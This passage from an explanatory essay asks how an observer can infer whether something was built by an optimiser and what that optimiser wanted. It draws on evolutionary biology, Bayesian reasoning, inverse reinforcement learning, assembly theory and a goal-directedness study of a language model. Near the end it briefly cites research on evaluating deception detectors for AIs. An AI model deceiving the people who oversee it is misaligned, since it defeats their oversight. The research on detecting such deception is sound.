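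Gould and Lewontin accuse many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. These biologists divide an organism into traits, assume that selection shaped each one for some use and, if one proposed use fails, look for another. For example, a museum label suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its front legs to help itself up from a lying position. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something. But the legs were a reduced version of its ancestors' longer ones, and they may have shrunk as a side effect of growing a larger head and hind legs.

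The paper also describes an experimenter who inferred a purpose too quickly. David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the model and their mates the first time, and less so the next two times. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals most fiercely while a rival could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males may have learned that the model was a fake. Barash could have tested this by showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When other researchers repeated the work with a related species, the males never attacked their mates after examining the model.

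By-products needn't make the traveller doubt that there was an optimiser, since spandrels are by-products of arches that somebody built. But they can easily mislead her about the optimiser's goal. If the chrome machine hums, for example, she may take the hum for a signal when it is only the sound of the gears.

Gould and Lewontin argue that a good fit between an organism and its surroundings isn't enough to show that selection produced the fit. Many corals and sponges have shapes well suited to the currents around them, largely because the currents mould them as they grow. Genetically identical members of one colony can take different shapes in different places. Selection may have produced the ability to respond to currents, but not each particular shape.

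They also report some ways to recognise a by-product. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a branching pattern that recurs on the shells of many molluscs, sometimes as ridges and sometimes as colour. On some clams nobody could see the colours, because the animals live buried or have a thick outer covering. The pattern also varied a lot where it seemed to do nothing, and much less where its form would work well on engineering grounds. With enough chrome machines, the traveller could make the same comparison. If the gears matched closely while the scratches on the casing varied, she would have some reason to think an optimiser had controlled the gears and not the scratches.

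### Complex fit as the evidence

Williams had warned against mistaking by-products for functions long before the spandrels paper. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, recalls Williams's example of a fox that keeps running along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws unavoidably flatten the snow, which makes each journey easier, but they aren't adapted for flattening it. Williams's rule is to call an effect a function only after ruling out chance. He thought the eye met this standard, and quoted Paley's description of its transparent lenses, the dark membrane at exactly the distance where they form an image, and the large nerve leading to the brain. Williams agreed with Paley that this arrangement was no accident, but attributed it to selection.

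Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural Language and Natural Selection*, develop this argument in reply to Gould and Lewontin. They call a system adaptively complex if it has many interacting parts whose details suit them to some function. Arches explain a triangular space, they argue, but not the picture of an evangelist inside it. Similarly, laws of growth might produce a hollow or a ridge, but it is absurdly improbable that they would put a clear lens and an adjustable diaphragm in front of light-sensitive tissue at the right distance. Pinker and Bloom regard selection as the only physical process that could produce this arrangement in an organism, because it is the only one in which being good at seeing affects what survives.

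The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Gould accepted that selection made the vertebrate eye, and Pinker and Bloom accept that many features are by-products. Pinker and Bloom say that the clearest cases of structure without selection have one part or a repeating shape, such as chins, hexagonal honeycombs and spiral markings. The superconducting cable is also a single part and the same all along its length. If it is found by itself, the case that it was designed therefore rests on its unusual material, and so on one estimate of what nature can do. Finding it with a generator and a motor matched to its current would add the fit between parts that Pinker and Bloom look for.

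A sceptic may find this circular, since even a lump of clay is perfectly designed to fill exactly the space it fills, if one is free to call that its function. Pinker and Bloom answer that biologists use far fewer functions than there are organs, and can connect each one to survival and reproduction. They add that unrelated species sometimes evolve the same solution, and that human tools may resemble organs that do the same job, as a camera resembles an eye. The traveller can also keep her list of functions short, but she can't connect the machine to its makers' final goal as a biologist connects an organ to reproduction.

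Complex fit also does not show that a thing has only one purpose. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) gives the example of feathers, which first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Both uses help explain why feathers are now so common. Botha (2002) objects that Pinker and Bloom apply the standard of complex design to language without drawing some of the distinctions the standard requires. The standard is easier to apply to eyes and gears, because an experimenter can remove or block a part and measure what stops working.

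### Order without an optimiser

Some striking order comes from physics alone. Salt normally forms cubes because its atoms stack in a cubic pattern, but salt that grows in water containing glycine, a common amino acid, can form crystals with twelve diamond-shaped faces. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that a perfect twelve-sided salt crystal would be undeniable evidence of design, however simple its shape, but "twelve-sided" is too loose a description to support that inference, just as "superconductor" was. A crystal with twelve regular pentagons for faces would be far more surprising, because a repeating lattice of atoms can't produce that shape.

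The Giant's Causeway in Northern Ireland has some 40,000 closely packed basalt columns. Most have six sides, though many have five or seven. They formed as lava cooled, shrank and cracked. The cracks spread inwards from the surface and settled into a pattern that releases strain efficiently. Drying starch cracks into similar columns. According to legend, a giant built the causeway. An observer who didn't know how shrinking materials crack might well have thought such columns very unlikely to form naturally.

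A natural process at Oklo, in Gabon, looked even more like the work of a designer. In 1972, analysts at a French nuclear fuel plant noticed that uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors use as fuel, made up about 0.717% of a uranium sample instead of the usual 0.720%. Investigators traced the uranium to the mine at Oklo, where some of the ore had lost a much larger share of the isotope. The ore also contained the remains of elements produced when uranium atoms split. A nuclear chain reaction had taken place there about two billion years ago.

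A man-made reactor that uses ordinary water needs enriched fuel, and engineers have to slow the neutrons and control the reaction. At Oklo, all of this happened naturally. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so two billion years ago it made up more than 3% of natural uranium, about as much as in modern reactor fuel. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction. When the rock grew too hot, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped. It started again once the rock cooled and the water returned. The reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The chemist Paul Kuroda had worked out in 1956 that ancient uranium deposits could sustain such reactions, sixteen years before the first example was found.

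Suppose a traveller who didn't know about Kuroda's work had found the spent uranium. The numbers here are invented. Before the find, she put the odds in favour of builders at 1 to 10,000. She thinks builders would leave such a deposit 1 time in 100 and nature would do so 1 time in a billion. That ratio of 10 million raises the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of builders. Then she learns that a rich deposit of this age, with water running through it, would become a reactor about 1 time in 100. The two likelihoods are now equal, so the spent uranium is no longer evidence either way, and the odds return to 1 to 10,000.

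As with the cable, she could have allowed from the start for being wrong about nature. Even a 1% chance of an undiscovered natural route that worked one time in a hundred would have left the odds at 100 to 1 against builders. Oklo also shows that she should look for separate parts made for particular jobs. The site had fuel, a way to slow neutrons and a kind of control, but the ore and water provided all three. Kuroda's physics would not have explained a shaped vessel and pipes to carry off the heat.

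Kuroda showed how a nuclear reactor like the one at Oklo could form without a designer, and Darwin showed how organisms could. Unlike the physics at Oklo, however, natural selection is an optimiser. Eyes had seemed almost impossible without a designer. Darwin's theory made them far more likely without one, so they became much weaker evidence for a designer but remained evidence of optimisation.

### How readily people see purpose

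People tend to see purposes in nature. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, found that American schoolchildren in the first, second and fourth grades were more inclined than adults to explain features of both living and nonliving things by what they were for. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, found that Romani adults in Romania with more Western education were more selective about such explanations, which suggests that schooling matters more than age in outgrowing them.

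Education may hide the tendency without removing it. In *Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) had adults judge explanations as correct or incorrect quickly, at a moderate speed or with no time limit. People in a hurry accepted more false statements about purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They didn't accept more false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so haste hadn't just made them careless.

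Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to mark 100 one-sentence explanations true or false. Half the scientists had just over three seconds for each sentence, and the others had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time accepted about 15% of the unwarranted statements about purpose, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Those in a hurry accepted about 29%, though they remained accurate on the control statements. Students and members of the public accepted more than the scientists did, roughly half overall. In a second study, as The Psychologist reports, humanities academics did about as well as the scientists, so scientific training seems to give no more protection than a long education does.

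The experiments show that a feeling of purpose comes easily, even to people who know better. They don't show that the scientists secretly believed someone had designed the trees. A person with three seconds to answer might read "so that" as a statement about effects, and none of the scientists had to decide whether an unfamiliar object had a maker. As a rough illustration, if an observer gets this feeling from 90% of made objects and from 29% of natural ones when in a hurry, or 15% with time to think, the feeling gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of a maker, or 6 with more time. The traveller's estimate for the cable gave a ratio of 25 million, nearly all of it from her knowledge of superconductors.

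## Can optimisation be measured without naming its goal?

A feeling of purpose is weak evidence, so the traveller might prefer a measurement. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*. An observer ranks all the possible outcomes by the optimiser's standard, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (fraction of outcomes at least as good)

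The score is in bits, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews proposals of this kind, gives the example of the second-best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits.

Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. An alternative is to weight each outcome by its probability if the optimiser did nothing. These probabilities are called the default distribution. Ten bits of optimisation then means that an outcome at least this good would happen by default one time in 1,024. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but anyone who can put a number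 on the difference already knows most of what they would use the measure to find out. The traveller's default is whatever unguided nature produces, which was already the least reliable figure in her calculation.

The score also doesn't depend on how the optimiser got its result. Someone whose only skill is telling better outcomes from worse will score about 10 bits by drawing 1,024 outcomes at random and keeping the best. One critic of Yudkowsky's measure complained that it leaves out the number of trials. This omission is useful to the traveller, who wants to count natural selection as an optimiser despite its many failed trials.

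Her main difficulty is that she doesn't have the optimiser's ranking, which the formula requires. As with the string of coin tosses, she could invent a preference to fit whatever she found. A clump of dirt with 2^1000 possible arrangements would then score 1,000 bits however it was arranged, so she would learn nothing from the score.

### Charging for the goal

Yudkowsky's fix is to penalise goals by the length of their descriptions. He asks whether the whole message describing the evidence would be shorter if it included a statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is.

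Suppose the traveller finds 30 stones in a row, each black or white. Listing the colours takes 30 bits, one per stone. She could instead state the pattern somebody was aiming at, the number of stones out of place, and which stones they are. The number out of place lies between 0 and 30, so stating it takes about 5 bits. Suppose "alternate, starting with black" takes 9 bits in a code fixed in advance.

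| Row of stones | Supposed goal | Bits for the goal | Bits for the mistakes | Total | Saving on 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly alternating | Alternate | 9 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Alternating, with two stones out of place | Alternate | 9 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| Random-looking | Exactly this row | 30 | 5 | 35 | −5 |

Each bit saved doubles the likelihood ratio, so the perfect row favours the goal over random colours by about 65,000 to 1, and the row with two mistakes favours it by about 150 to 1. A goal invented to fit a random-looking row takes as long to state as the row, so including it makes the message longer. Counting the goal's length as part of the message applies an ordered prior, since a goal that takes 9 bits to state gets a weight of 1 in 2^9.

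The example also shows why optimisation power can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. Only 466 of the billion or so possible rows match the alternating pattern with two mistakes or fewer, so the row with two mistakes has about 21 bits of optimisation power. Subtracting the bits needed to specify the goal leaves 12, and subtracting a further penalty for the optimiser's unknown skill leaves about 7.

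A short description isn't enough to show that there was a goal. "The colours alternate" is at least as short as "somebody wanted the colours to alternate". Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, since saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing. He thinks attributing a goal to a system becomes useful when disturbing the system makes its intermediate steps hard to predict but leaves its final result predictable.

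### Agents and devices

The goal therefore has to be compared with the best mechanical description, as it was in the test with the triangle and the balloons. Orseau and colleagues based that test on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. This doesn't help with a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally short. The intentional stance is much more useful for the network that chooses moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because "it wants to win" is very short, while a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

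The device hypothesis in that test covered about 280 trillion possible tables of reactions. Both agents and devices could make mistakes, and the calculation averaged over their possible error rates. Each hypothesis started with a probability of one half, so the posterior odds equalled the likelihood ratio.

An agent doesn't have to be efficient to be recognised. In one run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. In another run it followed the walls, and a simple rule for turning at walls predicted its path so well that the odds favoured a device by more than 10 million to 1. An observer might also say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls, but the test didn't compare this explanation with the device, because avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals that the agent hypothesis allowed.

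Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version, which weights every computable device and every computable goal by the length of its program. A device's program may then contain a planner and a goal, which limits the odds in favour of the agent hypothesis. If the planner takes 20 bits, those odds can't exceed about a million to one. One remedy is to give less weight to slow programs as well as long ones, which reduces the weight of devices that plan.

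An observer can use this method without interfering with the system, but she needs a record of what the system did at each step and what else it could have done. A finished object seldom provides that record. A trail of footprints that avoids every bog and ends at a well might be enough, but a length of cable doesn't show what choices its makers faced.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare a goal with pure chance instead of a mechanical rival. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at one end or the other. For each level of skill at getting the cheese, they construct the most random prediction consistent with that skill. They then choose the prediction that best fits the mouse's behaviour and measure how much better it does than a coin toss. If the mouse goes towards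 the cheese 80% of the time, the average natural logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for the coin, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because both are equally unlikely to happen by chance.

If nobody knows the goal, a computer can search a set of goals for the one with the highest score, but the search may again produce an invented goal. If a goal can concern the system's own actions, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the top score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting what a goal can be about, for example to where the mouse ends up.

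They tried both versions on a simulated walker in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The walker had to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. Its score fell towards zero as more of its moves became random. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and had the walker take the best route each time. The score for the real goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of optimisation. But the score from the search stayed high, because the walker always headed for the nearest target squares, as it would if those were its only goal. The search correctly detected that the walker was optimising, but suggested too narrow a goal.

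One of their theorems supports the traveller's reliance on means. If a system can affect a result only through some intermediate thing, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the result. Suppose the builders can affect the output of diamonds only by changing how much power reaches the workshop. An observer who tracks the power will find at least as much goal-directedness as one who counts the diamonds. She can do this without knowing about the diamonds, as long as she thinks of tracking the power.

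To use the measure, an observer has to be able to run other behaviours in the same surroundings and see what would have happened. It therefore can't be applied to a finished object, or even to a recording of behaviour.

### Changing the world to see what happens

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that can set off left or right across ice. The mouse reaches the side it set off towards three times in four, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by setting off right and 30% by setting off left. An experimenter then intervenes by putting the cheese mostly on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to setting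 off left, it was going right because of the cheese and not from habit.

They contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any plug could, but a different rock would not have taken its place if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that the method can't help much when a system has only two possible actions, because naming the action is already a very short description.

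A finished object usually fails their test. If somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The cable is also a finished object, and the traveller can't rerun the process that made it. She might be able to use natural variation in place of an experiment, for example if cables are thicker wherever they carry more current. She would still need to be careful, because local currents also mould corals into different shapes.

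### What the observer contributes

The existence of a goal that fits a system's behaviour is not evidence that the system is an optimiser, because some goal always fits. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any system, some combination of goal and beliefs would make its behaviour the best possible. The combination may be trivial. For example, if we assume a robot believes that it will succeed whatever it does, nothing it does is a mistake. Usually several combinations fit.

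Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that observers also decide where a system begins and ends. She calls a process goal-directed if it takes many different starting states to a few final ones. One example is a gas in two chambers joined by a small door. A demon, imagined by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, lets molecules pass only from right to left, so all the gas ends up on the left wherever the molecules started. If the observer ignores the demon, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If she includes the demon and its memory, the starting positions haven't been lost, because the memory still holds them. Some descriptions are still better than others. If the demon works only on some days, an observer who attributes the goal of shrinking to the gas will predict badly on the other days.

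Samengo's account also makes it hard to infer an optimiser from a single product. A car that has travelled once from one place to another hasn't shown that it can drive itself. To show that, it has to reach its destination from many starting points and in varying traffic. Similarly, a traveller who finds one cable has seen only one result of the process that made it, and doesn't know whether that process would produce a cable under other conditions.

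Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random and looking for cheese become indistinguishable. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every behaviour a score of zero here, which seems right, because none of the behaviours is evidence that the mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all three. They also point out that adding a second mouse makes each mouse's best move depend on the other's, and that the calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

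The problem of description is serious for naming the goal, but it matters less for deciding whether there was an optimiser. The mouse would go to the cheese under all three goals, so the traveller can add up their contributions without choosing between them.

### A test on a language model

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system failed because it lacked the goal or because it was mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by also looking inside the system. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, text maps of square grids and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floors to mazes.

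On open floors, all of the model's moves were on a shortest route, but in the densest mazes only two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who tested only for the assigned goal would count these moves as errors and miss the pattern.

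To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many failures may have come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the model's moves overall matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the reconstruction missed some of the information that guided them. Altering the activity in a single layer of the model also did not change its moves, so the study doesn't show that the model used the information the network extracted.

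The study covers one model and one simple kind of task. The researchers also stated the goal in their instructions, so the test can't show whether an observer could detect an unknown one. The test required thousands of moves and full access to the model's internal activity, and a finished object like the cable provides neither.

### Counting the steps to build an object

Assembly theory, developed by a group led by the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker, is an attempt to detect selection from objects alone, without assuming any goal. The *assembly index* of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. A row of 16 identical beads takes four steps, because each step can double its length, while a row of 16 different beads takes 15. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds.

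A complicated molecule might form once by accident, so the theory also counts copies. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly Theory Explains and Quantifies Selection and Evolution*, define the total assembly of a sample as

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

where aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies of it, and N is the number of objects altogether. A kind with only one copy adds nothing. Many copies of something that takes many steps to build suggest that a process is favouring it over the alternatives, much as Samengo's car shows that it can steer by arriving repeatedly.

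*Identifying Molecules as Biosignatures with Assembly Theory and Mass Spectrometry* (Marshall et al., 2021) turned this into a practical test. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. Molecules with a higher assembly index tend to give more distinct pieces, so the researchers could estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. They tested samples that included bacteria, yeast, minerals and a meteorite extract, and only material from living things scored above about 15. A low score doesn't rule out life, because living things also make many simple molecules. The test also can't distinguish selection from design, because chemists can make complicated molecules too.

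A threshold found this way is only as reliable as the range of non-living samples used to set it. If 30 such samples, chosen at random, all score below 15, the true share that would score 15 or more could still be nearly 10%. Justifying a much larger likelihood ratio requires a chemical reason to think that unguided processes can't reach the threshold.

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) challenged that reason in *Molecular Assembly Indices of Mineral Heteropolyanions*. They calculated assembly indices for clusters of atoms that form in water, without any involvement of life, and become part of mineral crystals. The most complex, in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, reached 21. A defender of the threshold could apply it only to molecules that exist on their own and that a mass spectrometer detects in quantity, but it would then be a rule about one kind of sample rather than a general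 sign of selection.

Other critics question whether the index adds anything new. *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory and their Classification of Molecular Biosignatures* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary data-compression methods separated living from non-living samples as well as the index did, or better, on the same kind of data. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2024) replied in *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity* with worked examples showing that the index differs mathematically from several standard measures of compression and entropy. They also stress that the theory relies on the number of copies as well as the index. The mathematical difference answers the claim that the index is just an old measure under a new name, but it doesn't show that the index is better at detecting life.

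The threshold of 15 can't be applied directly to machines. If atoms are the basic parts, a grain of table salt with 10^18 of them would take about 60 steps to build, well above the threshold, even though its pattern only repeats. The requirement for identical copies excludes the grain, since no two grains match atom for atom, but it also excludes a cable or a chrome machine if the traveller has only one. She could treat whole gears as the basic parts and look for repeated arrangements of them, but nobody has established what score unguided nature could reach on that scale. The index also doesn't depend on what an object does, so the cable's lack of resistance, her main reason for suspecting builders, doesn't affect its score.

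## How much does a product reveal about what its maker wanted?

The traveller learned much more from the cable about whether there were builders than about what they wanted. To learn their goal, she has to compare possible goals with one another, rather than compare builders with nature as explanations for the cable, and she needs a different kind of feature to do it.

### A cable and some diamond dust

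The traveller earlier considered four equally probable goals: making diamonds, making paperclips, running computers and keeping a city warm. She put the likelihood of a cable under these goals at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave an average of 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

P(Y | X, O) = P(X | Y, O) × P(Y | O) / P(X | O)

For diamonds this is 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.3, or about 0.33, so seeing the cable raises the probability she gives diamonds from one in four to one in three.

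Suppose she then notices fine diamond dust on the floor. Using invented numbers again, assume diamond makers would leave such dust half the time, and builders with any of the other goals would leave it one time in a thousand. Assume also that the dust and the cable are independent given the goal.

| Goal | At first | After the cable | Likelihood of the dust | After the cable and the dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
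| Diamonds | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Paperclips | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Computers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| A warm city | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The dust is much weaker evidence of an optimiser than the cable, since a meteorite can make diamond dust by striking rock that contains carbon. If nature would leave such dust at 1 in 100 sites like this, the dust by itself would favour an optimiser by only about 13 to 1, compared with 300 million to 1 for the cable. But the dust favours diamonds over each rival goal by 500 to 1, whereas the cable never favours one goal over another by more than 2 to 1. The traveller started with 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal. The cable removed about 0.04 bits, and the dust removed nearly all the rest. To infer the builders' goal, she should therefore look for features that few goals would explain.

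The answer of 0.996 depends on two assumptions. The first is that, for any given goal, the cable and the dust are independent. If builders polish their cables with diamond grit, anyone who makes a cable may leave dust, whatever the cable is for. Raising the likelihood of dust to 0.2 for the other three goals, given that there is a cable, lowers the probability of diamonds to about 56%. The second assumption is that the list of goals is complete. Suppose the traveller adds builders who want cutting tools and make diamonds for the blades, with the same prior as the others and the same likelihoods as the diamond makers. Diamonds and cutting tools then end at almost exactly 50% each, because the dust shows that somebody was making diamonds but not whether the diamonds were the final goal.

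People use similar reasoning to tell whether one maker copied another. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews experiments in which children and adults looked at pairs of designs. Two identical tracks with a needless bend suggest copying. They suggest it much less if an obstacle makes the bend the efficient route, because two makers could easily have arrived at that design independently. Similarly, a good solution to a common problem is poor evidence of a particular goal.

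### Recovering a goal from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which the observer sees behaviour as well as its results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns which actions earn the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal and found that there are usually a great many.

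Their condition is that in every state, the agent's usual action must be at least as good as any alternative, assuming that the agent behaves as usual afterwards. If R lists the reward for each state, this means that for every alternative action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent acts as usual, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, since it makes every action equally good, so no observation can rule it out. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly.

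Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, preferring functions that are zero in most states. This usually gives a sensible answer, but the observer doesn't see the margin, since an agent that slightly prefers the left-hand path and an agent that would hate to go right both go left every time.

Mistakes can be more informative than perfect behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, but they offer a solution for agents whose choices are partly random. Suppose an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the option's value to it. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, the agent picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3 units, 95%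 of the time. An observer who counts the choices can work out which option the agent prefers and how strongly.

### Changing the surroundings

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why an observer can't pin down a reward function. The first, *representational* unidentifiability, is harmless. It arises because adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes what the agent does. They also include the all-zero reward under this heading. The second, *experimental* unidentifiability, arises when two really different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The observer can sometimes remove it by changing the environment.

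In their example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, but if another square, y, lies on the routes it would take anyway, it may also value y, though less than x. Moving the walls shows that it does value y, because it now goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. The observer can then calculate a minimum value for y. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, the agent stays wherever it arrives, and every other square is worth nothing. An agent that would rather walk 4 steps to y than 11 to x must then value y at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21%.

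An experimenter who could arrange the surroundings in any way would need few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's method first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. One experiment can contain many choices, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 1,024 states, ten experiments find the best state and ten more find the worst. The agent then chooses between getting another state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best, that state's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best. Each experiment can halve the uncertainty about every state's reward at once, so ten more experiments fix each reward to within about a thousandth of the whole range.

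Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter who could only build walls. The agent lived in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. They report that it was effective to use a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

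These results assume that the agent always behaves optimally and keeps the same goal in every maze. Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built on language models. But the advice to vary the circumstances applies more widely. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. To find out whether the whining is a habit or a plan, they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical.

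The traveller can't rearrange the planet, but its builders may have worked in more than one place. Suppose she finds twenty structures, some beside volcanoes and others on open ice. All twenty contain a diamond press, but only those far from a heat source have a long cable. She could then conclude that the cable was a means the builders used when they needed it, and that the press was closer to what they wanted.

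### Wanting the wrong thing or planning badly

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. For example, someone who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

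Any reward function is compatible with any policy if the observer may choose the planner freely, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer, or in more mazes, would not help.

An ordered prior would seem to be the natural remedy, since it let the traveller set aside goals that somebody had invented to fit the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They describe three explanations that fit any policy and are about as short as an explanation can be:

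- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply produces the policy.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and it chooses well.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always chooses the worst option.

Each of these accounts takes little longer to state than the policy itself. A realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to specify how biased the person is and in which situations. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separated what these people wanted from their mistakes would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a full account of human biases whose length could be measured.

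Their point about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Builders who want diamonds and plan well would build the same factory as builders who hate diamonds but always pick the worst plan for their own goal. Inserting "not" in two places turns one description into the other, so the descriptions are about equally long. An ordered prior might still favour the ordinary builders by some fixed factor if negation took a few extra bits, but more evidence couldn't increase that factor.

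The two kinds of builders would do the same thing in every situation, so the traveller can predict them without knowing which kind they are. But if she wants to help them, she needs to know, because only one kind would welcome a gift of diamonds.

In practice, people agree on much of what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, which nobody can derive from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. The traveller relied on one when she put the likelihood of a cable at 0.4 for diamond makers, because she assumed that builders who want diamonds do things that help to make them.

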